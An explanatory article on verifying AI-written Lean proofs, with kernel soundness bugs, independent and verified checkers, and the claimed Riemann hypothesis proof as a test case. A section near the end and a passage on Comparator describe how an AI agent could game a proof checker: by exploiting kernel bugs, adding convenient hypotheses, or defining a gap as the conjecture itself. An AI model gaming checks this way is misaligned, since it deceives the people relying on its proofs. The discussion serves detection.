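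Comparator, which checks whether a solution proves the statement in a separate trusted file, deals with both problems. It compiles the solution in a sandbox and exports the proof to a plain data format. Outside the sandbox, it compares the two statements, checks the axioms and replays the exported proof through the kernel. It does not load Lean's compiled files directly, because they go straight into memory and could carry an attack. According to the tool's documentation, Reservoir's *Comparator*, the guarantee holds only if the user has not already compiled the solution, because doing so might have altered the trusted file. The guarantee also depends on the sandbox, the operating system and the hardware.

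The documentation includes a trick that Comparator cannot detect. Suppose a challenge asks for a proposition P and a proof that the Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to P. The setter wants P to be "true" or "false", which would settle the question. A solver can instead define P as the Riemann hypothesis itself and prove the equivalence in one line. The axioms are allowed and the kernel accepts the proof, so according to Reservoir, someone must also look at what the solver filled in.

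All of these checks still rely on the official kernel. An independent checker is a separately written program that re-checks the exported proof. One is nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. Another is lean4lean, which is written in Lean itself. Carneiro (2024) introduced it in *Lean4Lean* as the first complete checker for Lean 4 apart from the official one. If a proof has to pass both the kernel and nanoda, a false theorem can get through only if both programs wrongly accept its proof.

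Until recently, outsiders had to assemble these checks themselves. In December 2025, Yaël Dillies told Grechuk, in reply to him, that there was no gold standard for confirming that a purported proof proves its theorem. Since October 2026, Lean has had a single command, `lake check`, that exports a project and re-checks it in a sandbox. De Moura (2026) writes in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that the `--paranoid` option also runs four other checkers.

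### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

According to the Collatz conjecture, any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the conjecture, produced with AI assistance. It contained no `sorry`, and both the official kernel and a week-old version of nanoda accepted it.

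Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced the code to a short proof of False, a proposition that has no proof in a consistent system. Anything follows from False, so someone could have used the same bug to "prove" any statement. De Moura (2026) says in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the developers posted a fix one hour after Gopinathan's report. The repaired version of Lean came out the same day.

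A soundness bug lets a checker accept a proof of something false. In this one, the kernel failed to check one part of certain data-type definitions. Lean's front end makes that check before a definition reaches the kernel, so ordinary Lean code could not have triggered the bug, but Kumar's code bypassed the front end. nanoda also made the check, but its older version omitted an unrelated one, and the false proof exploited both omissions.

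A week before anyone reported the Lean bug, Jeremy Chen had reported the bug in nanoda, Bailey's program, and it had been fixed. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but could not rule out that the AI model had seen Chen's report. Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer, suggested that models strong enough to find such bugs had simply become available. Comparator would not have helped a user who ran it with only the official kernel. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) therefore told anyone who checks possibly malicious proofs to update both nanoda and Lean.

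De Moura stressed that this was a bug in the implementation, not a hole in Lean's theory. The theory is the set of rules for what counts as a proof, and the kernel is a program that is supposed to enforce them. The rules already forbade Kumar's definition. Once the developers added the missing check, the false proof failed and valid proofs were unaffected. If the rules themselves allowed a proof of False, every correctly written checker would accept it. Mathematicians would then have to change the rules and find out which of their theorems could still be proved.

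There is good evidence for his reading. The current version of nanoda applies the same rules and rejects the false proof. Carneiro had also shown earlier that Lean's logic is consistent if set theory with enough inaccessible cardinals is. But the distinction matters little to someone who relied on the kernel that week, since the theorem would have been false either way.

Some users proposed restricting the feature that let Kumar's code reach the kernel directly. De Moura called this misguided, because an attacker could also write compiled files by hand or alter the computer's memory. The kernel therefore has to reject a bad definition no matter how it gets there.

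### What the wider search found

For most of Lean's history, soundness bugs were very rare. Carneiro notes that nobody reported one in the kernel of Lean 3, the previous version, in its entire release history. In the summer of 2026 they came in quick succession. Lean's developers fixed one on 22 July, three days before Kumar's disproof appeared. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), Patrick Hulin found it with the help of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. Exploiting it required running hostile code in the same process as the kernel, so people who used Comparator were safe. Such code could have done cruder damage there even without the bug.

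After the Collatz episode, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI searched the kernel with an AI system specialised in cybersecurity and reported more programming mistakes. The August release notes, the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026), list twelve changes to the kernel. Five fix soundness bugs, including Hulin's and Kumar's, and a sixth fixes a possible one. The other six correct less serious faults or add precautions. Only two of the five bugs could have led someone who used Comparator without a second checker to accept an invalid proof.

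De Moura published a postmortem of the wider bug hunt on 24 August, and the next release, in September, fixed three more bugs that allowed a proof of False. Selsam had found all three with OpenAI's internal models. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) explains that only specially constructed input could trigger them, so they posed no danger to people checking only their own work.

One of the September bugs was in the kernel's cache of earlier results. A result could depend on which queries had come before it, and an OpenAI agent turned this into two different exploits. nanoda rejected both. Another bug made the kernel accept a term it should have rejected. nanoda accepted the resulting false proof too, although lean4lean is thought not to have the bug. The remaining bug was in Lean's runtime, the supporting software that every compiled Lean program uses. On a machine with at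 least 18 gigabytes of free memory, it could corrupt the kernel's data enough to produce a proof of False. Checkers that do not use Lean's runtime were not affected.

These results bear on an objection from Lawrence Paulson, who has worked on proof assistants since the 1980s. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, published on 30 July, Paulson (2026) wrote that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught a soundness error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. In the Collatz case, the second checker had failed as well. Independent checking also requires a system to store every proof in full, which takes a lot of memory. Two days after Paulson's post, de Moura reported that nanoda caught every mistake from Selsam's first search.

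This only partly answers the objection, because Selsam was looking for faults, and nanoda did not expose a false theorem that anyone had believed. Still, a checker that rejects deliberate attacks on the official kernel is doing what its users want.

Paulson's other argument is about the size of Lean's kernel, which has built-in rules for inductive types. These are data types defined by listing the ways to build their members. The natural numbers, for example, are built from 0 and "the next number". The Collatz bug was in these rules, and so were several of the bugs fixed later. Systems such as Isabelle and HOL Light derive the same constructions from a few basic principles outside the kernel, so a mistake in the derivation cannot lead to a false theorem. Paulson admits that this is tedious work and that Isabelle has had soundness bugs too. Lean's developers seem to accept part of his argument,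 since they are simplifying the kernel's logic. However, a mathematician who needs Mathlib cannot easily switch to another system.

### How much a second checker adds

How much a second checker helps depends on how often it fails on the same proofs as the first. As an illustration, suppose two checkers each miss a fault once in 1,000 cases. If their failures are independent, both miss the same fault with probability 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million.

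Now suppose that a tenth of each checker's misses have a cause that affects both, such as a subtle rule that both programmers misunderstood in the same way. Both checkers then fail for a shared reason in 0.1 × 1/1,000 of cases, or one in 10,000. Their other misses coincide by chance in fewer than one in a million cases, which hardly changes the total. The pair therefore fails about a hundred times as often as the simple multiplication suggests.

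Adding a third checker does not help much if the shared cause affects it too. If the failures were independent, all three checkers would miss a fault once in a billion cases, but the shared cause would keep the rate near one in 10,000. A checker with a different design would help more.

The bugs of 2026 give some idea of how large the overlap is in practice. The release notes and the first postmortem describe eight soundness bugs. For seven of them, they indicate whether nanoda had the same weakness, and it did in one case. One in seven is not far from the one in ten used in the example, but seven bugs are far too few for a reliable estimate, and people found them by deliberately searching for flaws.

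Checkers derived from the same code can share bugs. lean4lean had the Collatz bug because its treatment of inductive types is a port of the official kernel's code. The Lean Kernel Arena, a public site that tests checkers on valid and invalid proofs, had 36 checkers by late November 2026, including one in COBOL and one in the typesetting language TeX. Several are variants of one another, so a proof that passes all of them has had fewer than 36 independent checks.

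The calculation also assumes that checkers fail by chance, as they would on an honest proof with an unlucky mistake in it. Kumar's code instead exploited two unrelated bugs at once. Someone who knows of a bug in each checker can try to write a proof that exploits both, and the bugs' different causes then give no protection. Each additional checker still makes the attack harder, because the attacker has to find another bug and exploit it in the same proof.

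### Checkers that come with a proof

Testing can reveal bugs in a checker but cannot show that none remain. A verified checker comes with a formal proof that, under stated assumptions, it never accepts a false theorem. Paulson mentions an existing example, Candle, which is a verified version of the proof assistant HOL Light. Lean had no verified checker in July 2026. Carneiro had been working for years on such a proof for lean4lean, but it did not yet cover inductive types, where the Collatz bug was. De Moura thinks completing that part would have exposed the bug.

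In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) describes how he first tried to avoid verifying a whole checker. On 30 July he asked Claude to modify the checker nanoda so that it would justify each of its steps in a simple version of set theory. If it replaced one expression with another, for instance, it would also have to prove that both stood for the same set. This would not prove the program correct in general, but any particular proof it accepted would be safe. After a few weeks the modified checker could handle a sizeable part of Mathlib, but the extra bookkeeping made it too slow to be practical.

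His later checker, con-leche, does not need to justify each step, because a single proof about the program covers everything it will ever accept. The proof shows that every collection of definitions and theorems con-leche accepts has a model in set theory. De Moura says that Claude wrote both the program and its proof under Breitner's close supervision.

In such a model, each Lean type stands for a set, and each expression of that type stands for a member of the set. The proposition False stands for the empty set. Any proof of False that con-leche accepted would have to stand for a member of the empty set, so con-leche cannot accept one. This rules out the programming mistakes that caused most of the summer's bugs. It also answers doubts about Lean's logic, as far as con-leche applies it.

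The guarantee assumes that the set theory behind the model is consistent. con-leche's proof follows Carneiro's model of Lean, for which Carneiro assumed ZFC with n inaccessible cardinals, for every whole number n. The proof has to assume something stronger than Lean's logic because, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system that includes basic arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. Few mathematicians expect anyone to find a contradiction in these axioms, and a contradiction would affect much more than Lean.

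Relying on con-leche may be circular, because the official kernel checked its proof, and a bug in that kernel could in principle have let a bad proof through. But the faults of 2026 needed carefully constructed input, and an honest attempt to verify a checker is unlikely to trigger one by accident. The Lean Kernel Arena also uses con-leche's code as a test case, and nanoda accepts it.

A more practical gap is that the theorem concerns con-leche as written in Lean, while the computer runs a compiled version. The compiler might translate the code wrongly, or the runtime might fail. The runtime bug that Selsam found was of this type. Lean's developers also discovered that older versions of a standard library for arithmetic on large numbers could lead to false results, and the Lean Language Reference says that Lean no longer builds with them.

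Breitner responded with con-ron, a Rust translation of con-leche. He used AI to write the translation, then used a tool called Aeneas to prove that it follows con-leche's checking algorithm. De Moura thinks Rust's compiler and runtime are very unlikely to share a bug with Lean's. A false proof that got past con-leche because of a compiler bug would therefore probably fail in con-ron.

The two still have much in common. If the theorem about con-leche does not mean quite what readers think, con-ron has the same problem, because it inherits the algorithm. Both also read the same exported file, usually on the same hardware and operating system. Running them on different machines would reduce the hardware risk. Misreading the theorem is again a problem of statement fidelity, but here experts have to read only one statement, about one program, to trust every proof the program checks.

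The Lean Kernel Arena compares the speed of proof checkers by counting the instructions each one needs to check all of Mathlib and converting the count into minutes at a fixed rate.

| Checker | Language | Minutes for Mathlib | Proof of soundness |
|---|---|---|---|
| lean4lean | Lean | 40.3 | in progress |
| official kernel | C++ | 33.7 | no |
| con-leche | Lean | 17.0 | yes |
| nanoda | Rust | 16.0 | no |
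| con-ron | Rust | 9.6 | yes, through con-leche |

The verified checkers need at most half as much computation as the official kernel. Running on several threads can shorten the wait further, and de Moura reported that con-leche checked Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight threads.

con-leche and con-ron do decline some inputs that other checkers accept, because they do not support every feature of Lean. lean4lean has a different weakness. In the November results it wrongly rejected several valid proofs, including a test case that appears to be OpenAI's Navier–Stokes code, which con-leche accepts. A wrong rejection costs people time, because somebody has to find out which checker is mistaken, but it does not add a false theorem to mathematics.

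Size is now the main obstacle to checking AI-written proofs in several independent ways. One repository that de Moura mentions has more than 50 million lines, at least 20 times as many as Mathlib. He says that the current way of running external checkers does not scale to developments that large. Checking them will require a more compact export format and the ability to re-check only what has changed.

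### Whether AI systems exploit the bugs

An AI system asked to produce code that Lean accepts could either prove the theorem or exploit a bug in the checker. If the theorem is hard enough, a bug might be easier to find than a proof. In the summer of 2026, models found such bugs when people asked them to, which made this risk more pressing.

Breitner wrote on 3 December that he had not seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone had explicitly asked it to. He had seen only publicity stunts, in which people made an agent look sneaky. He is a developer who works on Lean's checkers, so he is well placed to hear of such cases. His report is still weak evidence that agents never do this unasked, because a successful exploit would look like an ordinary proof until someone examined it more closely.

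A proof that relied on one of the 2026 bugs should fail in the repaired kernel, so people can test for past exploits by re-checking older AI-written proofs with current software. New proofs can also be checked with con-leche. A bug in the official kernel cannot make con-leche accept a false theorem, whether the agent used the bug deliberately or by accident. This extra check takes minutes on a project the size of Mathlib.

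An agent looking for a shortcut also has easier options than exploiting a kernel bug. It could add a convenient hypothesis to the theorem, as in the code that Aristotle returned to Grechuk, or fill a gap in a definition with the conjecture it was supposed to settle, and a kernel would accept either change.

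## The Riemann hypothesis proof as a test case

Alpöge's code for the Riemann hypothesis is nearly seven times as long as Mathlib, and he released it without a written proof. Anyone deciding whether to believe the result had to confirm that the formal statement matches the hypothesis and that the code proves that statement.

### The hypothesis and its formal statement

For a number s greater than 1, the Riemann zeta function is the sum ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …. For example, ζ(2) = π²/6. Leonhard Euler showed that ζ(s) is also the product of 1/(1 − p⁻ˢ) over all primes p. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann extended the function to every complex number except 1 and showed that the distribution of the primes depends on its zeros, the inputs where it equals 0.

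The Riemann zeta function has what are known as trivial zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The Riemann hypothesis is that all its other zeros have real part 1/2. The hypothesis implies the best possible limit on how far the number of primes up to a given size can differ from its expected value. Thousands of published results assume it (Maier 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*).

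Mathlib's statement, `RiemannHypothesis`, consists of a few short pieces of Lean:

| Lean | In words |
|---|---|
| `∀ (s : ℂ)` | for every complex number s |
| `riemannZeta s = 0` | if ζ(s) = 0 |
| `¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)` | and s is not a negative even number |
| `s ≠ 1` | and s is not 1 |
| `s.re = 1 / 2` | then s has real part 1/2 |

The clause about negative even numbers removes the trivial zeros. Without it, s = −2 would be a counterexample, because ζ(−2) = 0 and the real part of −2 is not 1/2. The formula uses n + 1 so that n = 0 gives −2, n = 1 gives −4, and so on.

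*Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) recounts a "somewhat embarrassing episode" in which David Loeffler first announced the formal hypothesis without the clause `s ≠ 1`. Kevin Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg pointed out that nobody knew what Mathlib's ζ(1) was. The zeta function has no value at 1, but Mathlib's version does, because its construction subtracts 1/(1 − s) and Lean's convention for division by zero still produces a number at s = 1. If Mathlib's ζ(1) were 0, then s = 1 would be a zero with the wrong real part, and the formal statement would be false for a reason unrelated to primes.

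In Mathlib, ζ(1) is (γ − log 4π)/2, or about −0.98, where γ ≈ 0.577 is Euler's constant. Because this value isn't zero, the clause excluding s = 1 is unnecessary. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines*, a web page that removes each clause in turn, includes a Lean proof that the versions with and without this one are equivalent. Keeping the clause saves readers from having to do the delicate calculation of ζ(1).

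The formal statement covers everything the Riemann hypothesis does, because its exclusions remove only the trivial zeros and the point s = 1, where the zeta function is undefined.

Volunteers later tested Mathlib's definition of the zeta function in another way. Maier reports that they combined Alpöge's proof with an existing formalisation to derive Robin's inequality, and that the result passed a full run of Comparator. Robin's inequality states that for every n above 5,040, the sum of n's divisors is less than e^γ · n · log log n. It is equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis but does not mention the zeta function, so the derivation would very probably have failed if Mathlib had defined that function wrongly.

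### How general the generalised version is

The release also contains a proof of a generalised Riemann hypothesis, which concerns Dirichlet L-functions. These are variants of the zeta function in which the coefficient of 1/nˢ depends on the remainder when n is divided by a fixed number N. With N = 4, for example, one choice of coefficients gives 1 − 1/3ˢ + 1/5ˢ − 1/7ˢ + …. The rule that assigns the coefficients is called a Dirichlet character. Dirichlet used L-functions to study how the primes are distributed among the possible remainders.

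One of the release's statements, `DirichletLZerosOnLine`, is that every zero s of a Dirichlet L-function with `0 < s.re` and `s.re < 1` has real part 1/2. It covers every modulus N except 0 and every character χ. The first inequality has to be strict, because the statement would be false with `0 ≤ s.re`. For example, when N = 2 and the character is 1 on odd numbers and 0 on even ones, the L-function is (1 − 2⁻ˢ) · ζ(s), and the first factor is 0 at infinitely many points with real part exactly 0. The condition `s.re < 1` excludes no zeros, because Mathlib already has a proof that these functions have none with real part 1 or more.

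*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) specifies that "generalised Riemann hypothesis" here refers only to Dirichlet L-functions. Mathematicians often use the term for much broader families, such as the L-functions of elliptic curves. The statements about Dirichlet L-functions come from the release itself, so they have not had the years of scrutiny that Mathlib's statement of the original hypothesis has had.

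### What Alpöge released

On 20 November 2026 Alpöge posted a four-page note and an archive of Lean code in 14 parts. According to Maier, volunteers counted 175,187 files and about 819,000 theorems and lemmas. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an online map of the archive, identifies two files that contain the whole claim. One states four propositions, and the other proves them and Mathlib's `RiemannHypothesis` by citing theorems from the remaining 175,185 files.

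Alpöge explained in the note that he had not published a prose version because it ran past 250,000 pages. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that on 23 November he wrote on X that this figure was a joke. He had expected the text to be unreadable anyway, so he had decided to "lengthmaxx". The real length was about 60,000 pages. Maier quotes the mathematician Thomas Bloom, who was reacting to the larger figure, as more surprised by the length than by the claim. Even at 60,000 pages, the prose version is impractical to referee, since reading it at 50 pages a day would take more than three years. The correction doesn't affect the machine checks, which used only the code.

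Most of what is known about how Alpöge and Claude worked comes from Alpöge. His timeline runs from 6 October to 16 November, but the collaboration began earlier. An earlier paper with Claude as its author showed that at least about two-thirds of the zeta function's zeros lie on the line with real part 1/2, up from the previous record of 5/12. Alpöge and Ralph Furman independently worked through that argument again, and Eric Easley oversaw its formalisation in Lean.

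According to Torres, Konstantin Kakaes of *Quanta Magazine* described months of repeated work on the full hypothesis, guided by an expert. By contrast, most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt. Alpöge credits the decisive idea to Claude and admits that he has not mastered large parts of the argument. He seems to have chosen the direction and recognised what was promising, while Claude did much of the technical work. Nobody has published a record that would let outsiders divide the credit more precisely.

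The announcement came a day after Anthropic's stock-market debut, which invited suspicion about the timing. Alpöge called the cynical explanation false. Outsiders could download the code and check the mathematics without relying on his word.

### The first day of checking

Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, published the results of his checks as they came in. Most of them used an exported copy of the proof, a file of about 61.6 gigabytes that compresses to 7.7. His log for 20 November gives these times, in UTC:

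| Finished | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 16:43 | compiling all 175,187 modules | no errors |
| about 18:17 | replaying every module through Lean's kernel | all passed |
| 19:05 | nanoda on the export | accepted after 27 min 42 s on 80 threads |
| 21:19 | con-leche on the export | accepted after 3 min 15 s on 64 threads |
| 21:19 | con-leche's comparison of statements | all five theorems matched |
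| about 21:55 | lean4lean on every module | all passed, five after a second run |
| still running at 22:05 | Lean's default and "paranoid" kernels on the export | no verdict yet |
| still running at 22:05 | Comparator | statements and axioms passed, kernels unfinished |

The five modules that needed a second run had hit lean4lean's step limit, and they passed once Sutherland raised it. All five main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. Sutherland also confirmed that the 8,322 Mathlib files in the build were byte-for-byte identical to the official ones, because an altered copy could change the definition of the zeta function while leaving the theorem's wording intact.

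Three other runs gave no verdict on the proof. The copies of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean 4.36.0 could not check it because they did not support one of its data types. The newer version of con-leche in the table supports that type. The bundled copy of lean4lean could not read files from the older Lean version that Alpöge used.

That older version, 4.33.1, predates the September release that fixed three soundness bugs, so acceptance by its kernel alone would leave some doubt unless it already had the fixes. The other checkers address that doubt, because for each bug at least one of them is thought to be immune.

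There was a practical reason to use several checkers. Maier notes that some of Alpöge's code skips the checks that Lean's front end normally makes, leaving the kernel as the only safeguard. Ramana Kumar's false disproof of the Collatz conjecture had also bypassed the front end.

Sutherland and Michael Rubinstein, at the University of Waterloo, both ran their checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, so one company's AI had a hand in both the proof and its verification. But the checkers are ordinary programs, and anyone with about 100 gigabytes of memory can repeat the runs from Sutherland's files. Dozens of other people also compiled the code and reproduced the same export.

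Maier reports that con-ron had also accepted the proof by the morning of 22 November. A second build in a sandbox had produced the same export as the first, which makes it very unlikely that hostile code had tampered with the original build. The two Lean kernels were still checking the export, and Comparator's kernel stages had not finished. Buzzard had said he was waiting for Comparator, but Sutherland told *Scientific American* that the chance of anything "fishy" was approximately zero.

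### The certificate of 21 November

The Lean and Mathlib communities published their certificate the day after the release, with the endorsement of the two organisations that develop Lean and Mathlib. They used the four questions that Buzzard had posted on Xena nine days earlier as their criteria, and answered each one:

1. Experts in Lean and number theory have vetted Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis.
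2. The code compiles without errors.
3. Two separate tools confirm that the code proves exactly that statement.
4. Several checkers, two of them verified, accept the exported proof.

The certificate covers only the Riemann hypothesis and does not mention the theorems about Dirichlet L-functions, although they passed the same machine checks. Someone who wants to rely on the generalised result has to judge the statements of those theorems separately, which is manageable because they take up fewer than twenty lines. The certificate also leaves explaining the proof's ideas to future work.

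The communities list Lean's official kernel among the checkers that had accepted the export by 21 November. This is hard to reconcile with Maier's account, because Maier describes the kernel's run on the full export as unfinished a day later. Another volunteer may have completed a run that Maier did not know about. The discrepancy matters little, because the official kernel had already accepted every module when Sutherland replayed them.

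### A much shorter version

Volunteers also tried to shorten the proof. The Chinese news report *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* (Jay, 2026) describes a project that mapped the dependencies between parts of the code. The final argument takes up only 6.6 percent of the code. The rest builds the tools it needs, including established theories that Mathlib did not yet have. Deleting everything the main theorems do not use removed at most about 8 percent, and the trimmed version never compiled.

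Rewriting the proof worked far better. On 25 November Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, released a new version in two editions. The compact edition has about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original's length, and the readable edition has about 300,000 lines, including explanations. Jay reports that an ordinary 12-core machine can build the compact edition in one to two hours if Mathlib is already compiled. The original took 21 hours on a powerful cloud server.

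Jay also estimates that the compact edition corresponds to fewer than 1,300 pages of ordinary mathematics. That estimate uses the 250,000-page figure, which Alpöge had already withdrawn. The same calculation with 60,000 pages gives about 310 pages. Neither estimate is very reliable, because a line of compact code may contain much more of the argument than a line of the original.

The shorter proof allowed the slow checks to finish. Rubinstein reports that on 26 November Comparator confirmed all five statements of the compact edition, and that Lean's two kernels and four other checkers accepted the proof. The run took five hours. It was not sandboxed because Rubinstein's computers did not allow it, but Sutherland's sandboxed runs gave the same result.

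The two versions use different releases of Mathlib, and some lower-level definitions changed between releases. Artificial Wasteland quotes Sutherland's warning that he has not formally checked that the statements are equivalent. This is a reason not to treat the full Comparator pass as a check of the original code, but it does not weaken the case for the hypothesis, since the compact edition proves Mathlib's statement without relying on the original.

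### The Masullo draft

Another proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis appeared on the same day, in a 940-page draft that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. According to Landymore, it took him more than a decade. Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted the draft a year earlier than planned because of Alpöge's announcement. Brian Conrad, a number theorist, had been reading it for months.

Torres reports that about eight hours later Vakil added that several people had told him about problems in the proof, which they had found with the help of different AI models. AI systems sometimes report errors that aren't there, but here the author agreed that there were problems. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, wrote on 25 November that Masullo himself had said the draft was far from ready. The proof therefore remains unfinished, though nobody has shown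 that its approach is beyond repair.

Conrad may have found some of the same problems, and Masullo had not yet planned to publish, so it would be unfair to conclude that a few hours with an AI model beat months of reading by a specialist. Masullo's proof did rely more on readers to catch errors, because a gap on page 600 of his draft stays until somebody notices it, whereas a missing step in Alpöge's code would have stopped the theorem from passing. But a reader can follow what Masullo is trying to do in his draft. His approach could still be worth developing even though the theorem now has a proof, because it might reveal something that the existing proof does not.

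### What specialists have learned about the argument

Alpöge's note describes the method only in fragments, so most of what is known about the proof's structure comes from people who read the code, often with AI help. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, an online atlas, divides the argument into one hard estimate and two more familiar steps. The estimate concerns sums over primes such as this one:

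G(y) = Σ Λ(n)(y/n − 1) − y log y + (1 + γ)y

The sum runs over whole numbers n up to y, and Λ(n) is log p if n is a power of a prime p and 0 otherwise. The terms after the sum subtract its expected size, so G(y) measures how far the primes deviate from the expected pattern. If the Riemann hypothesis is true, G(y) stays within roughly 0.046√y of log 2π (about 1.8), which is a distance of at most about 46 at y = 1,000,000.

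A zero with a real part larger than 1/2 would cause bigger swings. If the real part were 0.6, for example, they would eventually grow like y^0.6. The hard estimate excludes this by giving an upper bound on suitable combinations of such sums. For any small ε, they stay below x^(1/2 + 9ε) throughout windows from Y to Y^(3/2), where Y can be arbitrarily large. With ε = 0.01 the exponent is 0.59, so a zero with real part 0.6 would eventually push the sum above the bound. The proof needs no matching lower bound, because the swings go in both directions.

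This rules out zeros to the right of the line. A symmetry between s and 1 − s then rules out zeros to the left, since a zero with real part 0.4 would imply one with real part 0.6. Two kernels have separately checked the deduction of the Riemann hypothesis from the ceiling, which is an explicit assumption. Readers who want to understand why the theorem is true can therefore concentrate on the estimate.

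The estimate is derived from a method that Sergei Stepanov used for an analogue of the Riemann hypothesis, in which curves over finite number systems take the place of the whole numbers. The method uses a polynomial that is 0 at every point to be counted. A polynomial of degree d has at most d zeros, but if it vanishes m times at each point, there can be at most d/m points, so a larger m gives a better bound for the same d.

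Multiplicity normally involves derivatives, but there is no obvious way to differentiate a whole number. According to Maier's summary of the note, Claude's idea was to imitate multiplicity with a chain of theta lifts, which carry highly symmetric functions from one group of symmetries to another. For a sum over primes up to x, the chain has about √x lifts, or about a million for primes up to a trillion.

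Controlling such a chain takes a great deal of modern number theory. On the day of the release, Tao (2026) wrote in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that the proof seemed to use the full power of arithmetic geometry and of the Langlands programme, which connects number theory with symmetry. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio told Kakaes that it draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years. More detailed surveys are still rough. The archive's online map uses an automatic classifier to assign each module to a field of mathematics, and the classifier agrees with a language model's reading only about half the time.

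Rubinstein's draft guide, which covers only the zeta function, comes closest to a conventional account. It derives the Riemann hypothesis from two estimates that it proves from published theorems and an upper bound for a weighted sum over prime powers, which is apparently the same kind of estimate as in the atlas. It also works out the simplest case of the construction in full. The upper bound still depends on the thirteen unproved hypotheses, so the guide explains the parts closest to classical number theory better than the new part.

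Alpöge expects the argument to become much simpler, and the rapid simplification of a result from October gives this some support. OpenAI had published a proof that Landau–Siegel zeros, hypothetical zeros of Dirichlet L-functions very close to 1, do not exist. Number theorists had spent decades trying to rule them out. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, mathematicians posted simpler versions within weeks, and Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, reduced the proof to three pages. But they started from a written paper, while the people simplifying the Riemann proof first have to recover its main estimate from code.

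## What length and conceptual depth do to checking

A proof of 17 million lines sounds hard to check, but checking involves several tasks, and some of them don't get harder as the code gets longer. People who call a proof long or deep may mean any of four things:

| Quantity | Work for a machine | Work for people |
|---|---|---|
| length of the written proof | none, since the kernel never reads it | referees have to read it |
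| length of the formal proof | time and memory | none for certification, but a lot for anyone who wants to learn from the code |
| size of the definitions behind the statement | very little | experts have to read every definition that nobody has vetted before |
| prior theory the argument uses | more code to check, unless the library already has it | readers need years of training to follow it, or have to trust it |

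A proof can be huge by one of these measures and small by another, as the Riemann proof is with its short statement.

### Short statements that few people can check

On 1 August 2026 OpenAI published ten results in mathematics and computer science, all with Lean proofs. *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (Kallel and El Louadi, 2026) reports that the proofs take up 20.6 megabytes and the separate files that state the theorems take up 55.6 kilobytes. A person who trusts Lean's kernel has to read only the statement files, which are 1/379 the size of the proofs.

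The twelve statement files are harder to read than their size suggests because they introduce 218 definitions of their own, even though every file imports Mathlib. The file on spherical codes has 60 definitions for four theorems, while the one on multicolour Ramsey numbers has only three definitions.

One of the ten results is a counterexample to Connes's rigidity conjecture that two groups of a certain rigid kind must be the same if the algebras of operators built from them are the same. The counterexample's statement file has 223 lines and 22 local definitions. Within a day of the release, a critic claimed that OpenAI's groups fail one of the conjecture's conditions, which requires every element except the identity to have infinitely many conjugates. A mathematician at OpenAI rebutted the critique, and others found an apparent error in it, but the dispute was still open four weeks later.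 Kallel and El Louadi conclude that the reading task is small but very few people can do it, because it takes a specialist in these algebras who also reads Lean fluently.

However, they say the formal statement includes the disputed condition in its standard form. The kernel has accepted a proof that the groups satisfy it, so the critic can be right only if the checker failed or one of the other definitions is wrong in a way that affects the groups. A critic now has to point to a faulty definition and can't just doubt the argument, which narrows the dispute a good deal.

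Specialists may not need to be very fluent in Lean either. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, says that about ten hours of classes were enough for him to check confidently that an AI had formalised his own papers correctly, though he describes himself as probably the worst student in the class. But he knew exactly what his theorems were supposed to say, an advantage that an outsider judging OpenAI's definitions would not have.

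### Fermat's Last Theorem and the theory behind it

Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is 129 pages long. Anthropic's formal version has 13 million lines, or about 100,000 per page of the original. Most of the difference comes from formalizing prior theory. A paper can cite a deep theorem, but Lean requires a proof of it, and Mathlib had very little of what Wiles relied on.

The argument is a proof by contradiction. It starts from a supposed solution of Fermat's equation and builds an elliptic curve from it, which is a type of cubic equation. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* outlines the remaining steps:

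1. Mazur's theorem shows that a certain set of symmetries attached to the curve cannot break into smaller pieces.
2. Wiles's method, which begins from a theorem of Langlands and Tunnell, shows that the curve corresponds to a modular form, a function with a great deal of symmetry.
3. Ribet's theorem replaces this modular form with a simpler one, of "level 2".
4. No modular form of the required type exists at that level, so the supposed solution cannot exist either.

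Claude had to prove the theorems of Mazur, Langlands and Tunnell, and Ribet, at least in the special cases that the argument uses.

Early attempts failed because the AI agents lost track of the state of the project. Anthropic reports that about 7 percent of the final code, not counting boilerplate, comes from those attempts. The successful run used a platform called Prove2Me, which keeps a shared graph of theorem statements and their dependencies. Dozens of agents worked from it in parallel between 7 and 17 August 2026. An agent could prove one statement while others were already using it to prove something else.

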